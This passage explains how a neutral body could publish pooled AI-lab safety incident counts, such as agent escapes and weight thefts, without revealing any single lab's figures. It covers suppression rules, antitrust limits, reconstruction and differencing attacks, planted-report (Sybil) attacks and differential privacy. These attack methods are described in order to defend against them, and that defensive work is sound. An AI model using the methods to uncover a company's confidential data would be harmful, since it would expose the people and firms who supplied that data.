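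An office can convert a dominance limit of k% for the two largest contributors into a value of p with the formula p = 100 × (100 − k)/k, so a limit of 85% gives a p of about 17.6. The guide recommends the p-percent rule over the dominance rule. The dominance rule compares the error in B's estimate of A's figure with the whole total instead of with A's figure, so an office using it will withhold some totals that would give B only a poor estimate.

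| Total | Labs reporting at least one | Share held by the two largest | Remainder as a share of the largest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escapes, 80 | 5 | 81% | 37.5% | Passes |
| Thefts, 7 | 2 | 100% | 0% | Fails all three |
| Biological misuse, 30 | 4 | 70% | 75% | Passes |
| All incidents, 117 | 5 | 79% | 48% | Passes |

US agencies differ in which of these rules they use. In the 2004 review, the Census Bureau used the p-percent rule for its five-yearly economic census, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis used it for data on foreign investment. The Agriculture Department's statistics service combined a threshold of three respondents with a dominance rule for its regular crop and livestock reports. The Economic Research Service checked only that the largest respondent held less than 60% of the total. A limit on the largest company's share alone can still let a rival estimate that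 company's figure closely. In an example from *Magnitude tabular data*, two companies contribute 50,000 and 49,000 to a total of 100,000. The total passes a 90% limit on the largest share, but the smaller company can subtract its own 49,000 and learn that its rival contributed at most 51,000.

The guide also says offices must keep the numbers in dominance and p-percent rules secret, and the five-lab table shows why. If B knows the limit is 85%, it knows the two largest labs account for no more than 68 of the 80 escapes. B has 25 of them, so A can have at most 43. Knowing the rule cuts B's upper bound on A's count from 55 to 43, uncomfortably close to 40. The Census Bureau doesn't publish its value of p. Five labs setting up a pool would probably want to read the rules before signing, so the neutral body could show them the formulas and keep the numbers secret.

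If no lab reported a theft, the total of 0 would pass two of the three tests, the dominance and p-percent rules, because the remainder and the largest contribution are both 0. Publishing that total would still reveal each lab's exact figure. A lab may be happy to let people know that nobody attacked it, but a zero for escapes could suggest that its monitoring is poor.

### Hiding the 7

Withholding only the 7 doesn't hide it, because any reader can calculate 117 − 80 − 30 = 7. The neutral body also has to withhold a second figure, a step called complementary suppression. Statistical offices have software that picks the figure whose removal loses the least information, often the smallest one left, which here is the 30. Readers then know only that the two hidden figures add up to 37.

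Each lab can narrow this down with its own numbers. Lab A reported 12 biological cases, so it knows there were at most 25 thefts. Lab B reported 6 thefts and 9 biological cases, so it knows there were between 6 and 28 thefts. Both ranges are far too wide to reveal the actual number, 7.

This protection fails if each hidden figure comes from a single lab. Suppose next year only B reports thefts and only C reports biological misuse. The published figures still reveal the sum of the two, so B and C can each subtract their own number to find the other's. With five labs and rare events, this would happen often.

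Statistical offices accept the loss of a second figure because their readers value the overall total. Labs have less reason to care about the total of 117, which combines escapes, thefts and misuse attempts that need different fixes. If the neutral body published the 80 and the 30 without the total, nobody could calculate the 7, and engineers would keep the biological figure. That looks like the better table for labs, provided no regulator publishes the total elsewhere.

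A blank also reveals information. If the body prints a 0 in years without thefts, a blank means that there was at least one theft and that very few labs had most of them. Some offices avoid blanks by adding random noise to the figures.

A lab can also agree to the exposure. The Agriculture Department's statistics service will publish a risky total in its regular reports if everyone at risk consents, and any of them can later withdraw consent. Lab E might not mind readers learning about one failed theft, but B would probably refuse. European offices that publish foreign trade figures protect only the companies that ask, because the usual rules would blank out a very large part of their detailed tables. The labs' lawyers would all ask for protection, so this approach would not change the five-lab table.

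### What rivals can learn by combining figures

The three tests cover a rival that knows only its own figure. As Lab B learns other labs' numbers, its estimate of Lab A's 40 escapes improves quickly.

| What Lab B knows | The most Lab A could have had | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Its own 25 | 55 | 37.5% |
| C's 8 as well | 47 | 17.5% |
| D's 5 as well | 42 | 5% |
| E's 2 as well | 40 | None |

With p at 17.6, the total of 80 becomes unsafe, by a hair, as soon as B learns C's figure.

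An extended version of the p-percent rule accounts for what the second-largest company can already guess about the smaller ones. If B can guess the combined 15 of C, D and E to within 7, it can estimate A's 40 to within 7 as well, and the total fails the rule. B could probably guess that closely by reading the news and hiring a few people from the smaller labs.

Statistical offices nevertheless tend to assume that companies don't pool their figures. *Magnitude tabular data* calls a coalition of this sort "rather unlikely", which seems reasonable, since companies would have to show each other the numbers they want to hide. Raising the threshold would also be impractical, according to the guide, because an office usually can't tell who knows what. If 99 of the 100 companies behind a total are listed and have to publish their figures, anyone could work out the last company's number, but it would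 be absurd for the office to withhold every total with fewer than 101 contributors.

An office that does expect a coalition can raise the threshold to two more than the number of companies it thinks will combine. Guarding against a coalition of three labs therefore takes five contributors, which is every lab in the example. The total of 80 escapes would still pass, but the total of 30 biological cases would not, because E reported none. No threshold protects a lab if the other four combine.

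The assumption that companies don't share their data with each other is much less likely to hold for AI labs than for mining companies. Six companies already exchange safety information under the Frontier Model Forum's contract, and three of them are setting up a standards body. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. Companies that agreed to a joint slowdown would probably compare safety data routinely.

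Someone could collect enough figures to work out a lab's escape count even if the other labs never colluded, which they seem to have little reason to do. The guide's example is a financial adviser who works for three of the four companies in a total and can therefore calculate the fourth company's turnover. Irregular, which runs security tests for several labs, could be in a similar position. A careful neutral body would test each total as if two rivals had combined their figures, and on that test it would withhold the 80.

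### The 1996 antitrust test and what replaced it

Antitrust enforcers once set stricter limits. In 1996 the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) promised that, barring extraordinary circumstances, they would not challenge health care providers for joining price or wage surveys that met certain conditions. A third party had to run the survey, using data more than three months old. Each published figure had to draw on at least five providers, with none supplying more than 25% of it, and readers must not be able to identify any one provider's prices or pay. The agencies wanted to stop hospitals from using surveys to coordinate prices. Businesses well outside health care came to rely on the test, according to the law firm McDermott's *DOJ clarifies stance on information-sharing practices with SOI*.

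The total of 80 escapes fails the 25% limit, because A reported 50% of them and B another 31%. The other totals fail as well, since the largest lab reported 86% of the thefts, 40% of the biological cases and 44% of the grand total. Five labs can pass only if they report similar numbers. To stay within 25%, a lab can report no more than a third of what the other four report together. A reported 40 escapes, so the other four would have had to report at least 120, but they reported only 40.

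The Justice Department withdrew the test on 3 February 2023, calling the 1996 policy "overly permissive" on information sharing, and the FTC did the same on 14 July. Both agencies now judge each case on its facts. In December 2024 the previous administration also withdrew the agencies' general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. The agencies asked for public comments on a replacement in February 2026 and were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A senior US official has since said that enforcers want to hear more about collaborations on AI safety before deciding whether they are a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

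The nearest thing to current numerical limits comes from the meat industry. On 7 May 2026 the Justice Department filed a proposed settlement of its case against Agri Stats, which collected and sold competing processors' data. Maniscalco, Dang and Stargard set out the terms in *What the DOJ Agri Stats Settlement Means for Healthcare Information Exchanges*. In reports that cover at least half of US sales, each combined figure must draw on three or more processors, and none may supply more than 70% of it. Data must be at least 45 days old on average, or 90 days old if they reflect production decisions. Agri Stats must also stop publishing rankings and lists of participants.

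The totals of 80 and 30 would pass the limits on contributors and shares, and the 7 would fail. But the settlement binds only Agri Stats, and labs would struggle with some of its other terms. One is keeping the list of participants secret, which a pool of frontier labs could hardly do. The settlement also lets Agri Stats publish an average for each quartile of the industry only if that average draws on at least three plants, according to the law firm WSGR. Four such averages would need at least 12 contributions, so five labs could not use them to see where they stood.

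Agri Stats was a third party between the processors, but it was still sued. The complaint in *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (Federal Register, 2026) alleges that processors could forecast each other's plans even though the company masked some of the data. In 2009 the head of Sanderson Farms, a chicken producer, told investors that Agri Stats reports showed nobody was going to raise production, so it made no sense for Sanderson to do so.

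In the complaint, the government also criticises Agri Stats for auditing members' data and for giving reports only to companies that supplied complete figures. A safety pool needs both practices to stop labs from hiding their incidents. The pool's data would be far less useful for raising prices, but its lawyers should expect to explain the resemblance to Agri Stats. Publishing the table would help, because the government objected to processors having information that their customers couldn't get.

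Labs that want certainty could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. Some antitrust experts polled by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November suggested such letters for AI safety work. A letter would give labs more assurance than passing a test that the agencies have abandoned.

### What delay and rounding add

The age limits in both antitrust tests make information less useful to a competitor, since last year's production plans are a poor guide to next month's. Delaying a table of incidents has the same benefits as delaying a written report, but it doesn't stop a lab from subtracting its own count from a total. Lab B can work out that A had at most 55 escapes whether the table appears in January or June, and by June a lawsuit may have revealed C's figure, which B could subtract too.

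Delay is bad for safety. A table for a calendar year that comes out three months after the year ends describes events that are three to 15 months old. A lab whose agents were escaping in January could not compare itself with other labs until the following April.

Rounding works better for the thefts. Suppose the neutral body withholds the 7 and rounds everything else to the nearest ten, publishing 80, 30 and 120. The real figures could be 75 to 84, 25 to 34 and 115 to 124, so the number of thefts could be anything from 0 to 24. The body no longer needs to hide the biological figure or the grand total. Rounding does much less for Lab A, because the upper limit Lab B can calculate for A's escapes rises only from 55 to 59.

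Wide bands protect A better. If the body reports "50 to 100 escapes", B can work out only that A had no more than 75. But escapes could then rise from 60 one year to 90 the next without changing the published band, and the neutral body exists partly to notice such a rise. Statisticians have also proposed publishing the range in which each hidden figure must lie. Offices haven't adopted this because they think most readers want actual figures, though engineers at a lab might be content with a range.

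### How much safety information is left

Engineers at Lab C who read the finished table would learn that the five labs had 80 escapes and 30 attempts at biological misuse in total, but they would struggle to judge their own 8 escapes. The average is 16, which makes C look twice as safe as a typical lab, but C is in the middle of the five, and A and B account for most of the total. The table also omits how many agents each lab runs, so C can't tell whether A is careless or just runs more agents.

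A pooled rate, such as escapes per million sessions across all five labs, would tell C more. *Magnitude tabular data* generally exempts ratios from these rules because readers can't add and subtract them like totals. The rules still apply where readers can closely estimate the denominator, both for a company and for the whole group. Rivals may well know roughly how heavily each lab uses agents, so the neutral body should run the same checks on the count behind the rate.

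The most serious loss from the table is the figure for attempted thefts. Six attempts at one lab could mean that it faces a determined attacker, and an attempt at a second lab could mean that the same attacker is trying others. Every rule in this family removes figures that come from few contributors, so it removes the rare events that a lab is least likely to learn about alone. Once labs B and E had fixed the weakness, the neutral body could still tell all five labs how the thieves tried to get in, without giving the number of attempts or naming the labs involved.

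## Testing a release by trying to reconstruct its inputs

The disclosure rules apply to each total separately, but a rival can combine all the figures it has. Before releasing a table, the neutral body can do the same and see how much it learns about the individual values behind the published statistics. Statisticians call this a reconstruction attack. With only five labs, a short program can run one in seconds.

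1. List every figure that readers will have, including earlier releases and other publishers' figures.
2. Write each one as an equation or an inequality. A total of 80 escapes becomes A + B + C + D + E = 80. A rounded total becomes a lower and an upper limit.
3. Add what each rival knows, starting with its own count.
4. Count the sets of whole numbers that still fit, and note the lowest and highest value each lab could have.

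### Working the test on the 80 escapes

In the example, labs A to E had 40, 25, 8, 5 and 2 escapes. If a reader knows only the total of 80, there are (84 × 83 × 82 × 81) ÷ 24 = 1,929,501 possible ways to divide the escapes among the five named labs. Ignoring which lab had which count, there are 20,282 possible sets of five counts.

Labs would want more than the total, because the total doesn't show Lab C whether its count of 8 is typical. Suppose the body also publishes the largest, median and smallest counts, as in an ordinary benchmark.

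| Figures published | Lists that fit, for an outsider | Lists that fit, for Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Total (80) | 20,282 | 1,495 |
| Largest (40) as well | 632 | 27 |
| Median (8) as well | 45 | 4 |
| Smallest (2) as well | 7 | 1 |

All seven remaining lists contain 40, 8 and 2. The other two values add up to 30, so they could be 28 and 2, 27 and 3, and so on down to 22 and 8. Lab B knows it had 25, so it can rule out every list but the true one. Lab D can do the same with its 5. Labs A, C and E learn less, because their own counts are already published, but they know that the second-largest count was between 22 and 28.

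Lab B still has to match 40, 8, 5 and 2 to its four rivals, which it could do in 24 ways. If Lab A runs far more agents than anyone else, the 40 is probably A's. Company size is a worse guide to the smaller counts, because differences in monitoring could easily change their order.

When five labs contribute, the maximum, median and minimum are each one lab's exact count. A standard deviation uses all five counts but is no safer. Publishing it as 14.4 would reveal the true list of counts to everyone, because the closest alternative lists would give 14.1 and 14.7.

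A large number of solutions can be falsely reassuring. If we count which lab has which value, 720 arrangements fit the four published figures, but every one includes a lab with exactly 40 escapes. *Generate-then-Verify* (2025) similarly reconstructed some households from census data with certainty, although many versions of the neighbourhood fitted the tables. The range of possible values for each lab is therefore a better measure of risk than the number of solutions.

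### Subtracting one release from another

Differencing means subtracting one published total from another to work out a single contributor's figure. Suppose the body publishes 80 escapes for all members and, in another table, 78 for members that sell cloud computing. If Lab E is the only member that doesn't sell it, Lab E had 2. Both totals pass the threshold, dominance and p-percent rules with the limits used earlier, so checking them separately would not catch the leak.

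A member that leaves can be exposed in the same way. If Lab E left at the end of the year, the next year's total would cover only the other four labs, and changes in their counts would make it hard to work out E's count by comparing the two totals. But the body might restate last year's total for the four remaining members as 78, to give analysts a consistent series. Subtracting 78 from the original total would then reveal that E's count was 2. Restating old totals to include a new member would expose the newcomer's count too.

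Corrections are harder to avoid, because labs keep finding old incidents. Suppose the body publishes a total of 80 escapes in March. In May, Lab C tells its customers that it has searched its logs again, and in June the body corrects the total to 83. Readers will conclude that Lab C found three more escapes. A search like Anthropic's last July, which turned up three incidents it had missed, would produce such a correction.

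The two totals may also come from different publishers. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025) describes this risk in a US census of jobs and wages. The data have 54 owners, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the states, and each can publish its own figures under its own laws. One state's release, combined with the bureau's, could undo the protection of another state's data.

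AI labs could soon face a smaller version of this problem, because California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way. If California published a total of three incidents and New York published a total of two, readers would look for a lab that had reported only to California. A common definition makes pooled figures far more useful to engineers, but it also lets readers subtract one state's total from another's and get an exact answer. If the states counted differently, the result would be meaningless, which would give labs some accidental protection.

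### Why small errors don't always help

Subtraction works best on exact figures, so a publisher might add a small error to each one. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that this fails to protect the data if an analyst gets too many answers that are too accurate. They considered a database holding one secret yes or no for each of n people. The analyst can ask how many people in any group have a yes, and the system returns a slightly inaccurate count.

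Suppose every answer is within E of the truth, and the analyst asks about every possible group. The analyst looks for any list of yeses and noes that fits all the answers to within E. In the group of people this list wrongly marks as yes, the true count is 0, so the system's answer was at most E. The list's count must be within E of that answer, so the group has at most 2E people. By the same argument, the list wrongly marks at most 2E people as no, so it is wrong about at most 4E people in total. With 10,000 people and errors of up to 5, it would be right about at least 9,980.

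An analyst could not ask about every possible group drawn from 10,000 people, but random groups are enough. A list that is wrong about 1,000 people, half in each direction, will typically miss the true count for a random group by about 16. If the answers are off by at most 5, a miss of more than 10 rules the list out, so roughly half of all random questions would eliminate it. There are many wrong lists, so the analyst needs many questions, but far fewer than one for every group.

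Cohen and Nissim's *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) summarises the result that, if the errors are much smaller than √n, an attacker can recover all but a small fraction of the database with a linear program, a standard method for solving many equations and inequalities at once. *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) describes the general approach as turning the released figures into approximate linear equations and solving for the secrets, which is the four-step test with approximate figures.

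Cohen and Nissim also tried the attack on Diffix, a commercial product from Aircloak that lets analysts query a database and adds noise to the answers. Through Aircloak's bug bounty, they attacked the production system, running in a test environment with a real dataset. They succeeded because Diffix answered unlimited queries very accurately.

*Diffix Elm* (2022) describes a later version that doesn't let the analyst choose who is in a group. An attacker can sometimes get around this if the database contains random text, such as ID codes, and the attacker already knows everyone's code. The attacker can then select a random group by asking about everyone whose code has a certain character in a certain position.

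The lesson for a publisher is to answer few questions or add a lot of noise. Dwork and Nissim, in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, explain that unless the number of questions grows more slowly than the database, the noise needed makes the database almost useless. The proof gives little precise guidance for five labs, because with n = 5 and errors of up to 1, it allows the attacker's list to be wrong about four of them. But the warning about the number of answers still applies, since four exact figures were enough for Lab B.

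### The attack on the 2010 census

The best evidence that reconstruction works at scale comes from the US Census Bureau, which attacked its own tables. To protect people in the 2010 census, the bureau swapped some households' records between locations before publishing more than 150 billion statistics, many of them for single census blocks, which can have as few as one resident. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to rebuild records of each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity.

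Some blocks can be reconstructed without software. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table shows that the resident was white, another that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he was not Hispanic. For larger blocks, the researchers wrote each published count as an equation and used a solver to find records that satisfied all the equations. *DeSIA* (2025), which studies attacks on fixed sets of statistics, explains that the unknowns in such an attack are the number of times each possible record occurs.

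The solver also calculated the most that any two solutions for a block could differ. For 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, the answer was zero, so only one set of records, with most ages in bands, fitted the tables. An attacker would know that the reconstruction of those blocks was exact without seeing any confidential data. Without two of the 34 tables, the 97 million would have fallen to 82.9 million. Similarly, adding one more statistic, the smallest count, to Lab B's table removed the remaining doubt.

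The rebuilt records had no names, so Abowd and colleagues matched them to commercial databases that listed people's names, addresses, sex and birth dates. They then checked the race and ethnicity they had inferred against each person's real census response. They were right for 68 million people, or 41% of those they matched.

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, criticized an earlier version because the bureau hadn't compared its results with chance, which they said would explain most of the matches. They were right about the overall figure, since guessing the most common race and ethnicity in each block would have been correct for 46% of the matches, more than the attack achieved.

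Abowd and colleagues accept this, but reply that the average doesn't show the risk to the most exposed people. They looked at people in exactly reconstructed blocks who were the only ones of their sex and age band in the block, and whose race or ethnicity was not the most common one there. For them, the attack was right 95% of the time. Guessing the most common answer was right 3% of the time, and guessing in proportion to the block's population was right 21% of the time, so chance can't explain the attack's accuracy. The bureau used random noise to protect the 2020 census.

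Muralidhar (2022) raises a different objection in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, that practically infinitely many reconstructions fit the tables and each would assign different identities. Measuring how much the reconstructions differ answers most of this objection. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of the records could change from one reconstruction to another, and none of the records for the 97 million people could.

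An attacker can learn something even when many possible datasets fit the published statistics. In *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised reconstruction many times and ranked each record by how often it appeared. They used an ordinary desktop computer and attacked realistic synthetic census data, because the real records have never been released. In one test on 50 census tracts, which are areas of a few thousand people, more than 90% of the records in roughly the top half of the ranking matched records in the synthetic data.

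To check that this wasn't luck, Dick and colleagues compared the attack with guesses drawn from similar people in the same county, state or country, and the attack beat them all. It lost only to guesses based on half of the tract's real data, which is an unrealistically strong baseline, and it beat those too when it started from the same half. *An Examination of the Alleged Privacy Threats of Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction* (2023) disputes that this endangers anyone's privacy. Dick and colleagues distinguish recovering a record from putting a name to it, though they think the second step is usually feasible.

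### Attacks on business tables

Business statistics are a closer parallel to lab data, and many offices protect them with suppression. An attacker can use linear programming to find the smallest and largest values that each hidden figure could have. Cox (2009), in *Vulnerability of Complementary Cell Suppression to Intruder Attack*, gives this table, in which the office wants to hide every count below five. (The total of 80 has nothing to do with the labs.)

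| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | hidden | hidden | hidden | 9 | 20 |
| Row 2 | 6 | hidden | hidden | 6 | 20 |
| Row 3 | hidden | 5 | 5 | hidden | 15 |
| Row 4 | hidden | 5 | 6 | hidden | 25 |
| Total | 18 | 21 | 18 | 23 | 80 |

The hidden top-left figure can be worked out exactly, even though every hidden figure has another in its row and its column. The hidden figures in rows 1 and 2 add up to 40 − 21 = 19, and those in columns 2 and 3 add up to 39 − 21 = 18. The first group consists of the second group's four figures plus the top-left one, so the top-left figure must be 19 − 18 = 1. A person choosing which cells to blank would easily miss this, but software that checks the range of values each hidden figure could take would catch it.

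Cox also found that publishing ranges instead of blanks, which might otherwise suit labs, can reveal the hidden figures. Suppose an office hides 10 and 5 in one row and 7 and 8 in the next, and assumes that readers can already guess each figure to within 50%. The tightest ranges it could publish are 7.5 to 12.5, 2.5 to 7.5, 4.5 to 9.5 and 5.5 to 10.5, and the true figure is exactly in the middle of each. Cox proves that this happens in any table if the office assumes readers' guesses are equally uncertain in both directions. A neutral body that published ranges would have to place them off-centre at random.

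The secret limit in the p-percent rule, p, can leak too. Suppression has to leave a margin of at least p% on either side of a risky figure, so p can be no larger than the narrowest margin around any figure that comes from a single company. With years of tables, that upper bound could get close to p.

Recent work suggests that suppression withholds a lot of data for the protection it gives. Webb and colleagues report that the Bureau of Labor Statistics hides about 60% of the roughly 3.6 million statistics in its jobs tables, but the method is designed to stop only an attacker who uses linear algebra and has no outside information. The researchers built their public test data partly by reconstructing businesses from redacted Census Bureau figures.

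*SoK* (2026) tested attacks on 1,000 records from a US survey of business owners. With some values suppressed, the best attack scored 42.3%, compared with 32.1% for always guessing the most common value. The gain is modest, but the attack was run on individual records rather than totals, so the result is weak evidence about a table like the labs'.

### What changes with five known companies

The census attackers needed about 5 billion statistics to rebuild 309 million records, or roughly 16 per person. Lab B needed four figures and its own count to work out five counts. *Generate-then-Verify* warns that its method could need far more computing on larger datasets, but a laptop can easily check all 1,929,501 ways of dividing the 80 escapes.

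The attackers also know much more than a census respondent, who knows about one household. Lab A alone contributed half of the 80 escapes. Cox therefore treats the companies in a table as a bigger threat than outsiders.

The argument about chance therefore needs a different comparison. Webb and colleagues assume that an attacker already has a rough estimate of each business's figures, from visiting it or reading its website, and ask whether the published data make that estimate more precise. Suppose Lab B already thought that Lab A had between 20 and 60 escapes. The total of 80 only lowers the top of that range to 55. Lab B can get the exact figure from the largest, median and smallest counts if it can guess that the 40 was Lab A's.

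That last step is weaker here than in the census, where the attackers could match on age, sex and address. A lab could deny that the 40 was its own, and a rival couldn't prove otherwise from the table. But a plausible guess may be enough for a sales team or a plaintiff's lawyer.

### Planted reports

An attacker who is a member can also change the figures by filing incidents that never happened. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that when only totals are published and the release rules are known, a company can craft reports that expose a competitor's incident when combined with the published figures. They call this a Sybil attack, a term for one party posing as many.

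The simplest rule to test is one that counts reports. Suppose the neutral body publishes the count for any category with at least ten reports. The seven attempted weight thefts in the example, six at Lab B and one at Lab E, would stay hidden. If Lab E invents three more, the body publishes a count of ten, and Lab E can subtract its own four to learn that its rivals had six.

Counting labs instead of reports is safer, but two dishonest labs can still defeat it. The theft total failed because only Labs B and E had any thefts. Lab A, which had none, could invent two, and Lab E could invent one.

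| | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real thefts | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Reported thefts | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

The total of 10 now has three contributors. The two largest hold 80% of it, below the 85% limit, and the remaining 2 is a third of B's 6, well above the 17.6% that the p-percent rule requires, so the body publishes the total. A and E then share their counts, subtract their combined four, and learn that B, C and D had six between them. As before, public denials by C and D would reveal that all six were B's.

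Open membership would make this easier. In a body with more than 100 members, a company could enrol several subsidiaries and reach a threshold of three without an accomplice. California's emergency office accepts reports from the public, so a rival's employee could file one even if the rival isn't a member of anything. In *DAP-PPM* (2023), the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, noted that it had added more considerations about Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as several, to its draft rules for combining measurements privately.

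Pustozerova and colleagues describe a harsher version, in which someone attacks a company that must report incidents, aiming to make its report disclose confidential information. Checking for false reports would not stop this, because the incident would be real.

### Defences

An analyst could catch invented reports by checking the logs before an incident counts towards a total, which would be practical with a few dozen cases a year. The body should also treat companies under common ownership as one contributor. The earlier test for two rivals combining their figures would flag the inflated theft total, since subtracting A's 2 and E's 2 reveals B's 6. Verification wouldn't stop a lab from holding back genuine reports until filing them would push a category over the threshold, so the body also needs firm filing deadlines.

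A fixed release plan prevents most differencing. Before any data arrive, the labs would agree which figures the body will publish, when, and for which group. Each year's total would cover that year's members, and the body would never restate it. Corrections from all the labs would be combined in the next annual release, although this would leave known errors in print for up to a year.

The body should test the plan on imaginary years as well as real ones. In a year when one lab had all seven thefts, publishing a total of 7 and a largest count from any one lab of 7 would show that every other lab had none. If the body dropped the largest count only in such years, its absence would reveal that one lab had all the thefts, so leaving a risky figure out of the plan altogether is safer.

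Query limits are harder to accept, because members will have good questions. A lab might ask how many escapes involved a particular supplier, but every numerical answer adds an equation that could help someone reconstruct the inputs. The body could record all its answers and rerun the test before giving a new one. If the new answer would narrow the range of possible values for some lab's data too far, the body could reply in words, for example by warning members to check that supplier's internet settings. It would have to answer every question on that topic in words, because withholding numbers only when they are revealing would itself be a clue.

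The labs wanted a median to see how they compare with one another, and the body could instead publish only the total and privately tell each lab its rank. If Lab C were told that it ranks third of five, 1,115 lists of values would still fit what it had learned, compared with seven under the public benchmark. Lab B, told that it ranks second, would learn that some rival had between 25 and 55 escapes. The protection would weaken if labs showed each other their rankings, so the agreement would have to forbid that.

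## Adding noise with differential privacy when there are five contributors

Every check so far depends on guessing what rivals know, so a neutral body can expose a lab by overlooking one former employee or court filing. Differential privacy removes the need to guess. The publisher adds random noise to each figure, and the amount of noise sets a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn from it about one contributor, whatever they already know. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the method in 2006. It works well for large populations, but with only five labs, the noise needed to hide any one lab's contribution usually makes the total too inaccurate to use.

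### What the method promises

The publisher first chooses a protected unit, which is whatever the noise has to hide. For a pool of labs, this could be a single incident or everything one lab contributed. A publishing method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one protected unit, and any set of possible results S,

P[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D₂) ∈ S]

Here P means probability, e is about 2.718, and the publisher chooses the number ε (epsilon). Changing or removing one unit can make any published result at most e^ε times more likely. If ε is small, the published figure would probably have looked much the same without that unit, so readers learn little about the unit from it.

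The formula also limits how much a published figure can change a reader's beliefs. Suppose Lab B thinks there is a 50% chance that Lab D had a theft, which is odds of 1 to 1. A figure published at ε = 1 can multiply those odds by at most 2.718, so B can become at most 73% sure. If B had started at 10%, it could reach 23%. At ε = 3, B could go from 50% to 95%.

Differential privacy limits only what readers can learn from Lab D's own data, so Lab B could still learn something about D. If the pool showed that agent escapes were widespread, readers would suspect that D had them too, even if D had never contributed.

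Readers can't undo the protection by processing the published figure. *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (Seeman, Sexton and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the method's basic properties, along with a rule for adding up the privacy losses from several releases.

### Hiding one incident or a whole lab

The simplest way to add the noise is the Laplace mechanism. The publisher works out the most that one protected unit could change the answer, then divides it by ε to get the scale of the noise, b. It then draws a random number z from the Laplace distribution, whose density is

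(1/2b) × e^(−|z|/b)

Small errors are more likely than large ones, and the average error size is b. If one unit changes the true answer by Δ, the probability density at any published figure changes by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b). Setting b = Δ/ε makes that limit e^ε.

Suppose the neutral body protects single incidents at ε = 1 and publishes the total of 80 escapes. One incident changes the total by 1, so the noise has a scale of 1. The published figure is off by 1 on average and within 3 of the truth 95% of the time, so it is almost as useful to engineers as the exact total.

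But Lab A reported 40 of the 80. Removing them changes the total by 40, so the limit for Lab A as a whole is ε = 40. The factor e^40 is about 2 × 10¹⁷, which is too large to give any protection. Lab B can subtract its own 25 from the noisy total and conclude that A had at most about 55, as it could from the exact total. If B also knows the figures for C, D and E, it can work out A's 40 to within about one.

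To hide a whole lab, the body needs to know how much one lab could change the total. A lab's count has no natural maximum, so the body sets a cap, say 50, and treats any higher count as 50. At ε = 1, the noise then has a scale of 50. If the true total is 80 escapes, the published total might be 35 or 140, and one time in ten it would be below zero. Noise this large hides Lab A, but it also obscures the true total.

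A lower cap means less noise, but it leaves out real incidents. With a cap of 25, A's 40 escapes count as 25, the total falls to 65, and the noise has a scale of 25. The average error is about 29, which is more than a third of the true total. That is roughly the best any cap can achieve in this example. The body couldn't choose that cap by looking at the labs' counts, because the choice would reveal something about them. Seeman and colleagues tried three sets of caps on a synthetic version of the Census Bureau's County Business Patterns, which counts businesses, jobs and payroll. None brought the errors for jobs or payroll close to a usable level.

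The labs would almost certainly ask the body to protect each lab as a whole, because they worry about what rivals can learn about the company. US statisticians already apply that standard when they suppress figures. *A History of the Economic Census and Disclosure Avoidance* (McKenna, 2019) explains that the Census Bureau has to protect a company's combined figure as well as the figure for each of its sites, which made its software much harder to write.

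### How many labs it would take

The noise needed to hide one lab stays the same as more labs join. With a cap of 50 and ε = 1, the total is off by 50 on average, so the error in the per-lab average is 50 divided by the number of labs. The five labs average 16 escapes each. To get the error down to 1.6, or 10% of that average, the pool would need about 31 labs.

| Labs | Error in the average per lab | Error as a share of 16 |
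|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 63% |
| 10 | 5 | 31% |
| 31 | 1.6 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.06% |

There are far fewer than 31 frontier labs. Admitting other kinds of company might not help, because the table assumes that newcomers have as many escapes as the first five. The alliance behind SAFE has more than 120 members, but if the same five labs still accounted for all 80 escapes, noise of 50 would obscure the total as much as before.

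### A yes-or-no question

One lab has much less influence on a count of labs than on a count of incidents. Suppose the body asks how many of the five labs had their model weights stolen this year, and the true answer is two. One lab can change the answer by at most 1, so at ε = 1 the noise has a scale of 1. If the body rounds the noisy result to the nearest whole number, it publishes the right answer only when the noise is between −0.5 and 0.5, which has a probability of 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%.

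At ε = 3 the chance rises to 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%, but a rival that was 50% sure about a particular lab could become 95% sure.

Low counts matter most, but the noise makes them too unreliable for a security team to act on. At ε = 1, if the body publishes negative results as zero, it would report no thefts 30% of the time when one lab's weights had been stolen, and at least one theft 30% of the time when no lab's had.

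The same noise would be harmless in a survey that found 37 of 400 companies had been hacked, because the published answer would be 36 or 38.

### How losses add up

Each release uses up some privacy protection. Seeman and colleagues explain that the privacy losses from two figures add up if both draw on the same unit's data, but if the figures draw on separate units, the overall loss is only the larger of the two.

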